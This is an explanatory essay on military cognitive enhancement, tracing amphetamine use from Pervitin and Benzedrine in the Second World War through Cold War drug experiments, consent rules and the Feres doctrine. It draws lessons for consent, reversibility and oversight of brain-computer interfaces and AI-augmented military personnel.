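# Military cognitive enhancement and what it teaches about governing brain-computer interfaces and AI-augmented personnel

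## What military enhancement is, and why consent differs under command

Military cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or devices to make healthy service members more alert or better at learning, remembering and judging. Armed forces have tried it since the late 1930s, at first with stimulant tablets and more recently with headsets that read brain activity and software that handles some mental tasks. Governments wrote rules about who has to agree, who supervises and what happens when something goes wrong. They designed most of these rules for pills and injections, so it is unclear how many can govern brain-computer interfaces and staff who work through AI systems.

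In 2000, a US Navy pilot facing a long patrol in the small hours could ask the squadron's flight surgeon, the military doctor responsible for aircrew health and fitness for duty, for Dexedrine. This brand of the amphetamine dextroamphetamine came in 5-milligram tablets that aircrew call go pills. The pilot first took a trial dose on a day without flying (a ground test), then signed a consent form, which appears in *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's guide for flight surgeons. By signing, the pilot accepted that taking the drug was voluntary and that nobody could punish a refusal. The pilot also accepted that a commander, on the flight surgeon's advice, might find someone who refused unfit to fly the mission. These two conditions can both be true, but a pilot who badly wants to fly will probably give more weight to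 the second.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025), flight surgeons in every US service may still prescribe dextroamphetamine to aviators when a commander authorises it, and its use is voluntary. Civilian pilots may not use stimulants at all. Military demand for stimulants is more likely to grow than shrink. In *Fatigue Management Training for Maximum Endurance Flight in the Mobility Air Force*, Jensen expects crews of US transport and tanker aircraft to be on duty for up to 48 hours at a stretch in a Pacific war, twice the present limit.

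### One tablet, three purposes

When a doctor prescribes Dexedrine for attention deficit disorder, the drug is medical treatment for a diagnosed condition. When a tired pilot takes the same tablet, it is a fatigue countermeasure, meant to restore performance lost to lack of sleep. It would be cognitive enhancement if a rested pilot took it hoping to fly better than usual, because cognitive enhancement is an intervention intended to raise a healthy person's alertness, memory, learning or judgement above their normal level.

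The Navy guide relies heavily on this distinction. It calls the go pill "performance maintenance" and treats enhancement as something else, perhaps achievable one day. Yet it also describes a fighter squadron in the 1991 Gulf War in which some pilots took the tablet on the way out, expecting it to sharpen them, so the same drug was being used for a different purpose. The distinction is also unclear in current policy. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), a manual amended in 2022, reserves go pills mainly for missions that disrupt sleep, but it also lets commanders authorise them where sleep is undisturbed and the drug "would otherwise be beneficial to the mission". That might still mean countering tiredness that builds up in flight, but it might also mean enhancement.

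Definitions of enhancement vary with the baseline. In the same manual, the Air Force defines it as taking special operators beyond "currently achievable and sustainable performance thresholds", by means ranging from drugs to body armour, software and artificial intelligence. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, define it as exceeding the limit of human biological potential and call anything below that limit optimisation. On their definition, a drug that gave an average recruit the memory of the best recruit in the intake would only be optimisation, even though it would raise the recruit's memory above its normal level. The individual's own normal level is the more useful baseline for questions of consent, since the individual bears the side effects.

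This matters mainly because the same rules don't cover all three purposes. An institution that can choose which purpose to cite can therefore choose, to some extent, which rules apply.

### What consent requires, and what rank does to it

Informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who knows the purpose, risks and alternatives and can refuse without penalty. Its modern form goes back to the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for human research that came out of the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors. The first is that voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

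Serving under command makes it harder to consent freely. *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (2020) distinguishes two sources of pressure. The first is formal, since soldiers train to obey and the person proposing the intervention may outrank them. The second is their comrades, who will often know about a refusal because units offer little privacy, and who may feel let down by it. Scholars debate in a separate literature whether soldiers can consent at all under these conditions, but even those who think they can must account for both pressures.

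The doctor's position is also awkward. A civilian patient can usually assume that the doctor works for the patient, but a flight surgeon works for the service, which in most settings owns the medical record and in most countries lets commanders see details of an aviator's health. Ediger, a US flight surgeon, judges in *Ethical Considerations in Use of Medications by Military Aircrew*, a paper for a NATO working group, that the pressure on doctors to prescribe probably comes more often from aviators than from their commanders. Aviators tend to see a drug for an illness as a threat to their flying career and a drug for a mission as a way of staying in it. A rule that guards only against coercion by superiors would not address this pressure from aviators.

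Ediger takes three safeguards for voluntary consent from the occupational-health literature: protection for those who refuse, effective education, and oversight by a relatively neutral body. The Navy scheme of 2000 did well on education, with briefings and a ground test, but it only partly protected those who refused. Flight surgeons reported on the drug's use to a Navy medical council, so oversight stayed inside the Navy.

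### Four routes to the service member

A service member can receive a drug or device through research, medical care or a protection programme that command orders, or as issued equipment. Who must agree to its use depends on the route.

In research, volunteers must agree in advance, and an ethics review board, which US law calls an institutional review board, must approve the study before it starts. The board weighs the risks to participants and checks how researchers will recruit them. The United States Code's *Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects* (2011) bars the Defense Department from paying for experiments on people without their prior informed consent, though the Secretary of Defense has a narrow power to waive this requirement. Supervisors and others in the chain of command must stay away while researchers recruit participants and obtain their consent, according to the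 department's checklist for researchers, *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements*. Florida Atlantic University's *Investigator Guidance* (2022), which covers defence-funded studies, also provides for a research monitor who can halt a study or remove a participant.

In medical care, the patient and the doctor must both agree to a treatment. The doctor may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a purpose not covered by the labelling that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, has approved. This is called off-label use, and it is common. The go pill is also used off-label, but a commander has to authorise it as well.

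The Department of Defense (2008), in its Instruction 6200.02, defines a force health protection programme as organised preventive or therapeutic care for a group of personnel in relation to military missions. These programmes typically provide vaccines and antidotes against chemical weapons. Command alone can decide to use a product that the regulator has approved for the purpose. An investigational drug, which is not yet approved and is allowed only under a study protocol, also needs the member's consent unless the President waives that requirement. An ethics review board must still approve the protocol, and a waiver lasts a year at most. The waiver cannot cover civilian employees or contractors, so they may have a right to decline an unapproved drug that troops facing the same threat beside them do not have.

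With issued equipment, only the command that issues it must agree. Nobody asks a soldier to sign a consent form for a radio.

The consent protections soldiers get depend on which of these routes is used. Michigan State University's guidance for researchers with defence funding notes that treatment and prevention under force health protection programmes do not count as research on human subjects. If a medical team gives forty soldiers a stimulant to learn whether it helps, their sergeant has to leave the room while the soldiers decide whether to take part. That rule does not apply if the team gives them the same drug to protect them.

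The Defense Department treats an approved drug as investigational when it is prescribed for an unapproved ("off-label") use only if the head of the FDA determines that the use requires it. Otherwise, under the Instruction, doctors follow standard medical practice, which it describes as prescribing to a patient "for any condition or disease". Ordinary tiredness in a healthy pilot is not clearly a condition or a disease. The Air Force still requires signed consent for off-label go pills, and cites the same Instruction as authority for doing so.

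### Brain-computer interfaces and AI-augmented personnel

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or measurements. A one-way interface might let an operator steer a drone or warn a supervisor that the operator's attention is drifting. A two-way interface also stimulates the brain. Some BCIs hold electrodes against the scalp in a cap or helmet, while others need surgery to place electrodes inside the skull. Devices that only stimulate the brain, such as headsets that pass a current of two or three milliamperes through the scalp, are a related technology.

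A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation or output in response, without a decision by the user. This affects consent because a pilot carrying a go pill decides again in the cockpit whether to take it, while someone using a closed-loop device decides when putting it on, and perhaps not after that. The recordings and anything inferred from them are neural data, which can be kept for years after the session.

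AI-augmented personnel are people who do their duties through an AI system that filters what they see, advises them or acts for them. One example is an intelligence analyst who looks at only the images a classifier has ranked highest. Davis and colleagues classify AI decision-support, BCIs and the stimulant modafinil together as cognitive augmentation. This grouping makes sense by purpose, since all three aim at faster or better decisions, but it makes less sense for consent. Consent rules were developed for interventions that alter a person's body, as a drug does, whereas decision-support software alters the person's job.

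A BCI headset could reach personnel by any of the four routes. It is research while scientists are testing whether it detects drowsiness, and medical care when a clinician uses it after a head injury. A surgeon general might include it in a protection programme. Or a unit might issue it as equipment, like a helmet, in which case it does not need the wearer's agreement. AI assistants will mostly be issued as equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) added a section on artificial intelligence to the service's rules for research on people, but those rules cover a system only while somebody is studying it.

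### Three meanings of "reversible"

Reversibility is the degree to which an intervention can be stopped and the person returned to their earlier state in body, skill and record. The word has at least three senses, and a product can be reversible in one sense but not in another. Writers on enhancement often treat reversibility as a single property. *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, for instance, assumes that armed forces will prefer wearable BCIs to implants partly because they are easier to reverse, and Davis and colleagues want designers to build in reversibility from the start.

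The most literal sense is that the substance or device leaves the body. A headset comes off in seconds, but an implant needs a surgeon. Drugs stay in the body after their effects fade. *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003), written for the Air Force's news service, reported that the lift from a dose of Dexedrine fades after about four hours. But the Navy guide gives the drug a half-life of about ten hours, so roughly 3 per cent of the dose remains after fifty. By the guide's rule of thumb, doses accumulate unless they are at least four half-lives apart, which is about forty hours for Dexedrine. The Navy's protocol allowed a tablet every two hours.

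Stopping an enhancement may not restore the person's health or skills. Ediger points out that worries about the health effects of the Gulf War surfaced after the operation, sometimes in people who had sought a medication before it. Skills may also fail to return, even when no drug is involved. An analyst who has spent three years working from machine-made summaries may no longer be able to read the raw reports, even after the software is uninstalled.

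Enhancement also leaves records that can affect a career. The go-pill consent form stays in the pilot's medical file after the drug has worn off. A finding that someone was unfit for a mission may still affect that person at the next posting. Neural data is even harder to withdraw, because copies spread and later analysts may infer things from it that nobody could when it was recorded.

### When an old case is a good guide to a new one

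A past case is a useful precedent when the feature that made its rule work or fail is also present in the new case. Stimulants and BCIs both act on the brain, but that alone is weak evidence that the rules for one would suit the other.

The ground test works because a bad reaction to a stimulant usually shows within hours, so one day without flying is enough to catch it. The same rule should work for a brain-stimulation headset that causes headaches or agitation in its first session. But a one-day trial would never detect the harm from an AI assistant that slowly erodes a navigator's unaided skill.

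The argument from necessity also depends on the setting. Elliott reported in 2003 that only fighter and bomber crews were allowed stimulants, because commanders could put extra pilots aboard tankers and transports. The drug was justified by the lack of anyone to take over, so the same argument doesn't apply to an office with a night shift, however tired its staff are.

Finding the feature that mattered means asking the same things of each episode, whatever the technology:

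1. Who could refuse, and what did refusing cost them? A right on paper counts for less if its price is the mission or the next promotion.
2. Who could stop it once it had begun? It might be the user, a doctor, an outside monitor, or nobody below the person who gave the order.
3. What did anyone record, and who held the record? Without one, a veteran who falls ill ten years later cannot show what the exposure was.
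4. What could anyone undo, in each of the three senses of reversibility?
5. Who paid for harm? The Navy's form of 2000 warned pilots of side effects from insomnia to addiction, and made no provision for compensating anyone who suffered them.

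## 1938 to 1945: stimulants issued before the evidence was in

The dextroamphetamine in a modern go pill is the more active of the two mirror-image molecules that make up an older drug, amphetamine. The American company Smith, Kline and French sold amphetamine as Benzedrine in the 1930s, first in an inhaler for blocked noses and then in tablets. Germany had Pervitin, a brand of the closely related methamphetamine. During the Second World War, several armed forces bought these tablets by the million for healthy people, and military doctors wrote some of the first rules on who could have them.

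### What the drugs do

Some nerve cells communicate by releasing dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers involved in alertness and drive. They store the messengers in small packets, release a little at a time, and pump them back in through transporter proteins in the cell membrane. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (Dodd, Ospina-Pinillos and Markowitz, 2025) describes how amphetamine disrupts this cycle in two places. Inside the cell, it blocks the pump that fills the packets, so the messengers leak out of storage. At the membrane, it reverses the transporters, so they push the messengers out of the cell. The person becomes more alert and energetic, usually more cheerful and less hungry, and their pulse and blood pressure rise. Methamphetamine affects the dopamine transporter and the heart more strongly, and its effects last longer.

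The tablet keeps people awake and lifts their mood through the same chemistry, so a service that issued it for one effect would also get some of the other.

But Benzedrine could make men feel better without improving their performance. In March 1941 Norman Mackworth, a researcher for Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), tried it on sailors at Aberdeen and Scapa Flow. *‘Not … like a rum-ration’* (Pugh, 2017), a history of the Royal Navy's policy, reports that sailors doing heavy work got no more done, but most felt better while doing it. The drug could also impair men's judgement without their noticing. In 1943 the Air Ministry warned aircrew that a man on Benzedrine might feel "on top of things" while "making all sorts of mistakes".

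Official doses were modest. A Pervitin tablet held 3 milligrams. Durham's *Benzedrine Sulphate used in War Operations*, which draws on the British Army's written instructions, reports that the Army allowed 5 to 10 milligrams of Benzedrine every five or six hours, up to 20 milligrams a day.

### Pervitin in the German forces

The Temmler company of Berlin began producing Pervitin in 1938, and Germans could buy it without a prescription until 1939. Otto Ranke, a physiologist at the Military Medical Academy in Berlin, got the army interested in it. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate* (Schleim and Quednow, 2018) dates an experiment at the academy to September 1938, when sleep-deprived students worked after taking a placebo, caffeine or amphetamine. *The Nazi Death Machine* (Spiegel Online, 2005) reports that Ranke tested Pervitin on 90 university students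 in September 1939 and concluded that it could help win the war. These may be two experiments, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the later date is right, the student tests came at most weeks before military drivers tried the drug during the invasion of Poland that same month.

The testing was poor by later standards. Many subjects never learned what they had taken, according to Psychiatric Times' *What do we know about the health and drug consumption habits*, and researchers halted one trial because of palpitations. The recommended maximum was one to two tablets (3 to 6 milligrams) a day.

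Ranke was also among the first to object. Literary Hub's *The Doctor Who Made Addicts of the Nazis*, an extract from a book by the novelist Norman Ohler, describes young medical officers taking more and more Pervitin after learning of it through Ranke's tests. Ranke cancelled an experiment in 1939, warned of addiction and urged a ban within the academy, but medical officers still bought their own supplies before the Polish campaign. Historians have attacked Ohler's larger conclusions, though Richard Evans, a severe critic, credits some of the archival research.

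Nearly every account of 1940 gives the figure of 35 million tablets, but the accounts disagree on what it counts. Spiegel Online says that many were shipped to the army and air force between April and July, a total that includes a similar product called Isophan. Durham says the German forces consumed that many between April and June. Ohler told DW in an interview that the army ordered that many before attacking France. Some of the tablets ordered or shipped may not have been taken, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit for the campaign.

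The total is also smaller than it sounds. In *Hitler and the Nazis were high on drugs* (2017), written for CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, Evans divides it among the more than three million troops who took part and gets just over ten tablets each for six weeks, enough for five to ten days at the recommended dose. But most of the tablets went to tank crews, and most soldiers received none. Evans accepts that the drug mattered to crews who drove through the Ardennes for three days and nights without stopping.

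Doctors soon worried about the effects on users, and there were a few deaths. Leonardo Conti, the Reich's senior health official, pressed for restrictions, and on 1 July 1941 the government brought Pervitin under the Opium Law. Spiegel Online reports that the forces still received ten million tablets that year. Facts and Details' *History of Amphetamines and Methamphetamines*, a web compilation and a much weaker source, puts total production for 1941 at only 7.5 million. Stock left over from 1940 might explain the gap. Either way, military issue fell sharply from its peak but did not end. Historians disagree about why. Rasmussen sees the fall as a response to the drug's dangers, while Snelders and Pieters put more weight on social and legal pressure.

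### The RAF bans Benzedrine, then approves it

The Royal Air Force (RAF) moved much more slowly. *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate* (Pugh, 2016) reconstructs the RAF's deliberations from official minutes and letters. On 30 August 1939 Group Captain Robert Saundby, responsible for operational requirements, asked the medical service about "a harmless stimulant" that would let crews work for abnormally long periods without rest. The doctors suggested Benzedrine but warned that people reacted to it differently. Saundby then advised colleagues to avoid the word "drug" because it might cause misunderstandings at home or supply enemy propaganda.

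In late September the medical service wrote to the RAF's principal medical officers to forbid issuing Benzedrine to pilots on duty, because even small amounts could produce alarming symptoms in some people. No one had any data on how the drug worked in flight.

The Flying Personnel Research Committee, a body of military and civilian experts that the Air Ministry set up that January, was largely responsible for gathering evidence. The MRC reported in September 1940 that Benzedrine was useful in emergencies but that continuous use would be ineffective at best. The committee then received laboratory studies of the drug's effects on altitude tolerance and on the minds of healthy adults. In May 1941 it asked Frederick Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist and authority on fatigue, to draw the results together.

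Bartlett concluded that Benzedrine slowed the decline in performance that came with tiredness, because it kept people awake and interested in the task. It did not raise performance, so on that evidence it was a fatigue countermeasure and not cognitive enhancement. Bartlett did not expect repeated use to cause real craving, but thought people might come to rely on the drug more than on themselves. Bartlett recommended medical control, no regular use, a proper rest afterwards and a trial dose on the ground. Almost sixty years later, the US Navy's go-pill scheme of 2000 also included a ground test.

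Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor, next tested the drug in flight on Coastal Command crews, who flew very long patrols over the sea. The trials were single-blind, so the crews did not know who had the real tablet, but Winfield did, and his expectations could have affected what he noticed. In October 1941 he reported that careful use was justified for selected pilots and gunners in aircraft where nobody could sleep, and asked squadron doctors to record how much each man took and how often. He had also noticed that some crews were beginning to take Benzedrine secretly, but the ban remained in place.

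As late as the summer of 1942, the vice chief of the air staff, Sir Wilfrid Freeman, defended restrictions on stimulants to Churchill's office. He argued that bomber crews could not count on rest between doses because they might fly several times in two or three days, and that testing every pilot's reaction would overload the doctors. He also feared that pilots who used stimulants regularly would break down sooner.

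These objections remained, but the policy changed within about three months. In August the MRC advised the Army that nobody who had to make important decisions should take Benzedrine. Early in September the flying committee inferred that it was unsuitable for pilots and navigators but acceptable for air gunners. Harold Whittingham, by then head of the RAF medical service, wanted the gunners alert on the way home. Later that month Winfield delivered a report on twenty bomber sorties, which concluded that every crew member, pilots included, could take the drug on every operation of a six-month tour, provided that each man decided for himself. The report added that men who were kept awake afterwards could take less of it or have a small dose of a barbiturate sedative on landing.

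After three years of caution by the RAF, Whittingham recommended approval and the Air Council agreed. By late November 1942, aircrew could use Benzedrine "under skilled medical supervision". The Air Council also asked for more flights to verify Winfield's findings, but the RAF approved the drug before arranging them.

Circumstances had probably changed more than the evidence. From April 1942 Bomber Command's heavy bombers flew without a second pilot, and high losses that winter regularly threatened its ability to operate. The US Air Force made a similar argument in 2003, when it allowed stimulants only for crews with nobody to relieve them.

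Squadrons did not apply the safeguards consistently. A medical officer on a bomber station could be responsible for up to 2,000 people. Pugh found no aircrew account of a ground test, and veterans who answered a questionnaire indicated that none took place. Miles Tripp, a bomb-aimer, recalled that anyone could ask for a tablet or two after a briefing. Doctors elsewhere took more care and told crews to take the tablets half an hour before reaching the target.

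### What the Navy and Army did with the same research

The Royal Navy approved Benzedrine in September 1941, more than a year before the RAF did. It gave the approval in a confidential handbook that reprinted Bartlett's paper in full. The limit was 10 milligrams in twelve hours, at most once a week and only after a test dose. The Admiralty added its own requirement that the ship carry a medical officer.

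Bartlett had recommended the drug especially for officers and highly skilled specialists. Senior naval officers had already taken it in May 1941, during the pursuit of the German battleship *Bismarck*. The doctor on the cruiser HMS *Norfolk* gave Benzedrine from a private stock to the admiral, the captain and several others, who had slept about half an hour in five days. In August 1942, the Army's advisers came to nearly the opposite view from Bartlett's. They thought a man in authority should not take 10 milligrams, and could take 5 only if he had used the drug before without ill effects.

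The Navy offered the drug to its commanders, the Army restricted commanders' use of it, and the RAF extended it from gunners alone to entire crews within weeks. All three used much the same research, which evidently did not settle who should have the tablets. Operating conditions explain some of the difference. A bomber crew usually knew when its sortie would end, but soldiers and sailors often did not know when they could next sleep.

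The Navy started early but was not a heavy user in action. Macdonald Critchley, a naval neurologist who sailed with Arctic convoys in early 1943, found that mistrust of Benzedrine was fairly widespread, mainly because people feared its after-effects. His report led the Navy's personnel research committee to recommend relaxing the rules for small craft without a doctor. The Admiralty never relaxed them, and reissued the handbook unchanged in 1946.

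Between August 1942 and June 1943, British authorities ordered about 28 million amphetamine tablets for naval and merchant survival kits. An expert committee had recommended them largely because euphoria might ease suffering and help people in lifeboats hold on, although nobody could ethically test this. The Admiralty also took responsibility for leaving the legally required word "poison" off the containers. Pugh suggests that the label might have spoiled the effect on morale.

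### Alertness or morale?

In *Medical science and the military* (2011), the historian of science Nicolas Rasmussen accepts that leading scientists tested amphetamine thoroughly, but argues that the results never gave solid grounds for approving it and came too late to be decisive. In Rasmussen's account, the British and American forces adopted the drug because military men liked its effect on mood, which was to make people more confident and aggressive and to raise morale.

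Some of the British record fits this. The lifeboat tablets were openly meant to lift spirits. Mackworth's sailors felt better but did not work harder. Durham describes a bomber pilot under Winfield's observation who suddenly dived below the clouds into heavy anti-aircraft fire and scored a direct hit. In Durham's account, Winfield praised the determination and aggression that Benzedrine gave.

Pugh disputes the thesis for the RAF. Winfield's report did include such scenes, but Whittingham's case to the Air Council was about staying awake and preventing mistakes on the flight home, when crews were most tired. Senior officers treated the mood effects mainly as a danger. The Army likewise instructed doctors not to use the drug for euphoria, which it associated with irresponsibility and talkativeness. Former aircrew also remembered the tablets almost entirely as a way to stay awake. Their testimony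 is fairly weak evidence, as Pugh recognises, because people recall emotions poorly and few veterans would want to tell an interviewer that they had enjoyed a drug that now has such a bad reputation.

Pugh has the better case on the motives of the RAF's leadership, since it rests on what they wrote to each other while deciding. Rasmussen's point about the evidence holds up better. The November 1942 decision relied heavily on one doctor's observations over twenty sorties, and the Air Council wanted those observations checked. None of the trials Pugh describes compared how often crews came home with and without the drug, which is what a commander would most want to know.

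Rasmussen's argument also covers the American forces, which Pugh does not examine. According to Durham, the US Army's supply service gave commanders packets of six tablets for each soldier in 1943. Marines used Benzedrine at Tarawa that November, and paratroopers took it in the Normandy landings. At that scale, doctors are unlikely to have given everyone a test dose.

### Dependence, and the legends

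According to Dodd and colleagues, doctors had reported two cases of psychosis after amphetamine use by 1938, but nobody could tell whether the drug had caused the illness or only exposed it. Physicians also disputed the early reports of addiction, so Bartlett's reassurance about craving, though wrong, was a respectable opinion in 1941. The profession fully recognised the risk of addiction only in the 1960s.

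*Beyond America's War on Drugs* states that many American soldiers became dependent on amphetamines and kept taking them after the war, when supplies were easy to get; strict federal control came only in 1965. The number who did so is unknown. *Ritual to relief*, a 2025 review, cites an estimate that 16 million US soldiers had been exposed to the tablets. About that many people served in the US forces during the entire war, so the estimate probably includes everyone who could have obtained a tablet.

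Japan's post-war methamphetamine epidemic is the best-known case of stimulant misuse spreading from the military to civilians. The Japanese forces had issued the drug under the name Philopon, including to pilots before suicide missions. The usual explanation is that leftover military stock reached the civilian market at a time of great hardship. *Chemical 24/7* dates the health ministry's ban on producing tablets and powder to 1948, three years after the surrender. Military issue and civilian sales both made the drug familiar and plentiful, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the later harm.

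Both the West and East German armies kept stocks of Pervitin until the end of the Cold War, according to *Meth Mouth*, a review of methamphetamine's dental effects.

Popular accounts claim much more than this. Evans says there is no evidence for Ohler's claim that Pervitin kept the whole German population going throughout the Third Reich. *Drugs for the Wehrmacht (c. 1940)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes military use as widespread but distribution to civilians as limited. For the Allies, Durham's figures of 72 million tablets for Britain and about as many for the United States add up to less than 150 million, while Dodd and colleagues repeat a total of 250 to 500 million doses. The British total was for all the services and included 28 million tablets for survival kits at sea, though a common claim is that British pilots received some 73 million.

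Durham finds little evidence that Benzedrine caused any major wartime disaster. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators would rarely have known who had taken it.

### Refusal, records and harm in this period

RAF aircrew could refuse the tablets, and some did. Several veterans told Pugh that the choice was always their own, and Pugh reports no punishment for declining. Others avoided the tablets because they thought drug-taking was weak or immoral, so some of the pressure from comrades in the RAF may have been against taking them. The German test subjects who never learned what they were taking had no real chance to refuse.

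Anyone could refuse further tablets, though those already taken would still have their effect. A naval doctor could also withhold further doses. In a lifeboat, that job fell to whoever was in command, and the MRC instructed them to give no more to anyone who became excitable.

Winfield's request for individual dose records seems to have had little effect. Pugh could not find even a total for the RAF's consumption, and the service's official medical history does not mention Benzedrine. The naval file that probably contains the *Norfolk* doctor's journal stayed closed until January 2026. A veteran with a drug problem in 1950 would have had great difficulty proving where it began.

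Most users recovered physically within a day or two, after a headache, a bad night or what one navigator called a "hangover". Dependence was much harder to undo, and Winfield's barbiturate for sleeplessness was a second habit-forming drug, given to treat the effects of the first. There was little personal record to erase, which protected careers and made later claims harder to support.

The British rules that Pugh describes cover doses, supervision and rest, but not compensation. The men, their families and whatever civilian doctors they could find had to deal with any lasting harm.

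## 1947 to 1987: secret drug experiments, written consent rules and the bar on lawsuits

After the Second World War, American researchers gave soldiers drugs in secret programmes, mostly for purposes other than enhancement. The Army was looking for chemicals that would incapacitate an enemy, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted drugs that would make prisoners talk. These experiments matter here because they tested the first written consent rules and led to lawsuits that settled who can sue when a military drug does harm.

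### From Nuremberg to the Pentagon

On 19 August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg gave their verdict on 23 Nazi doctors and officials. Several of the doctors had argued that their experiments differed little from earlier German or American ones, and that no international law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, this argument worried two American doctors working with the prosecution, Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander. In April Alexander had sent the court six points defining legitimate research. The judges expanded them into the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code.

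The first principle requires voluntary consent and defines it. The person must have the legal capacity to consent, be free of "force, fraud, deceit, duress" and similar pressure, and know enough to make an informed decision. Researchers must therefore explain the experiment's nature, length, purpose and method, and any hazards they can reasonably expect. Under later principles, the subject can end the experiment, and the scientist in charge must stop it if injury or death becomes likely.

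On 26 February 1953 the US Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, adopted the Code almost word for word for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. Wilson's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), also required written consent, signed before a witness. The civilian head of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment in writing. Everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in" an experiment had a personal duty to make sure the consent was genuine.

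Many of those people probably never saw the memorandum. The department marked it Top Secret, addressed it to the three service secretaries, and copied it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a research board. It stayed classified until 22 August 1975. A doctor running a test could therefore have a personal duty under a document he had no access to, and a volunteer could not check what the doctor told him against the rules.

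Some of the policy did reach the officials who oversaw the laboratories. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Vietnam Veterans of America v. CIA* (2015) describes a memorandum that Brigadier General John Oakes sent to the Army's chief chemical officer, its surgeon general and others in June 1953. Oakes repeated Wilson's policy and added that researchers had to have effective treatment available and enough animal data, and could not use an agent if they expected serious chronic effects. He also promised medical treatment and hospital care for all casualties.

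But the Army's guidelines did not define which experiments needed approval. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993) recounts that the Army submitted seven projects for approval in August 1953, five of them on nerve agents. It did not submit Operation TOP HAT, in which members of the Chemical Corps took part in tests of decontamination methods at Fort McClellan, Alabama. It had labelled the operation a "local field exercise". *Veterans at Risk* cites the criticism that this loophole allowed "selective compliance". Secrecy was therefore only part of the problem, since officials who knew the rules could also decide that an activity was not an experiment.

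The Army's 1990 regulation on research volunteers leaves a similar opening because it exempts training for combat readiness, proficiency or fitness. *Enhancing the Fighting Force* (Annas and Annas, 2009) notes this exemption and cites the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno's concern that such exemptions leave room for problems. A unit that tested an attention-monitoring headset during an exercise could perhaps classify the test as training and so avoid the consent rules for research.

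The Army first issued that regulation, AR 70-25, in 1962. It required voluntary consent but added an exception that was not in the Nuremberg Code or Wilson's memorandum. Researchers would tell volunteers as much about the experiment "as will not invalidate the results". The next sentence said that volunteers would be "fully informed" of possible effects on their health. A researcher who concealed a drug's identity could claim that the exception allowed it, but would have had trouble fully informing volunteers of the drug's possible effects.

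### Edgewood Arsenal

Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland was the centre of the Army's human research on chemical weapons. In the early 1950s American officials believed they had fallen behind the Soviet Union in this field, according to the Military Health System's *Cold War*. Between 1955 and 1975 the Defense Department exposed about 6,700 people to more than 250 chemical and biological agents, including nerve agents and mind-altering drugs such as LSD. Most of the research at Edgewood was on individuals, so staff also ran field tests of LSD at Fort Bragg in 1958 and Fort Benning in 1960 to see whether the drug would disorganise a whole unit.

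*Operation Delirium*, a magazine article about Edgewood, describes drugs that people there knew mainly by Army codes because the formulas were secret. Researchers never told the soldiers who volunteered which drug they had received or what its specific effects might be. A volunteer in a blind trial can still consent to receive one of several drugs without learning which, provided that he knows the possibilities and their risks. The soldiers at Edgewood joined the programme without that information.

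Oakes's promise of treatment for casualties led to no system for finding people who fell ill later. NPR's *Army to Provide Medical Care for Thousands of Veterans Who Were Test Subjects* (2017) reports that the tests ended in 1975, after the Army's chief of medical research admitted to Congress that his office could not monitor subjects' health afterwards. The Army's top lawyer, Jill Wine-Volner, wrote in 1979 that the legal need for a notification programme was "not open to dispute". In 1981 the Army expanded a database of people who had taken part since the early 1950s, and in 1986 it created a registry for current and future volunteers.

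Edgewood therefore left better records than the RAF's wartime use of Benzedrine did. But names alone were not enough to contact the people tested. In 2004 the Defense Department identified 6,387 people it had exposed to mustard gas and other agents in Second World War experiments. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could find contact details for 319 of them, or about 5 per cent.

Test subjects had also sworn to keep the experiments secret, and the government released them from those oaths only in 2011, according to *What This Case Is About*, a page by the veterans' lawyers. Until then, a veteran who kept his oath could not tell his doctor about the experiments, so the doctor would have had little reason to connect an illness with a drug given decades earlier.

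Long-term harm was hard to study because researchers had designed the tests to measure immediate effects, as the National Academies noted in a 2018 review. Since 1982 the National Academies had issued several reports on the possible lasting effects of particular classes of agent, including psychoactive drugs, and nerve agents and related chemicals. Researchers had also periodically checked the health of participants in some test programmes.

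With 6,700 people spread over more than 250 substances, many groups must have been too small for any such follow-up to reveal a rare effect. A man who had become ill after receiving an unusual compound could not learn much from results averaged across all the substances.

### The Feres doctrine

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the United States for injuries caused by its employees' negligence. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that service members could not sue under it for injuries that arise out of activity "incident to service". Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, and his widow blamed the Army for housing him in a building with a defective heating system. The Court decided two malpractice claims at the same time, one of them over an Army towel that surgeons had found inside a former soldier months after an Army operation.

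The justices reasoned that Congress had accepted liability only where a private person would be liable, and that no private person raises an army. They also noted that service members already had a uniform system of benefits for injury and death. In later cases the Court put more weight on military discipline, which it thought would suffer if soldiers could sue their superiors.

Under the Feres doctrine, a service member's claim against the government fails if the injury was connected with service, however badly the government behaved. A pilot who sued over harm from a stimulant taken for a mission would almost certainly lose, whether or not the consent form was adequate.

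### United States v. Stanley

James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 for what he thought was a test of protection against chemical weapons at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Researchers secretly gave him LSD, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Stanley* (1987). Stanley alleged that he received four doses that February. He said he later suffered hallucinations and memory loss and became violent, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Do military rites shave civil rights?* reported. He left the Army in 1969 and his marriage ended. He learned that he had taken LSD in December 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to help with a study of the drug's long-term effects on "volunteers".

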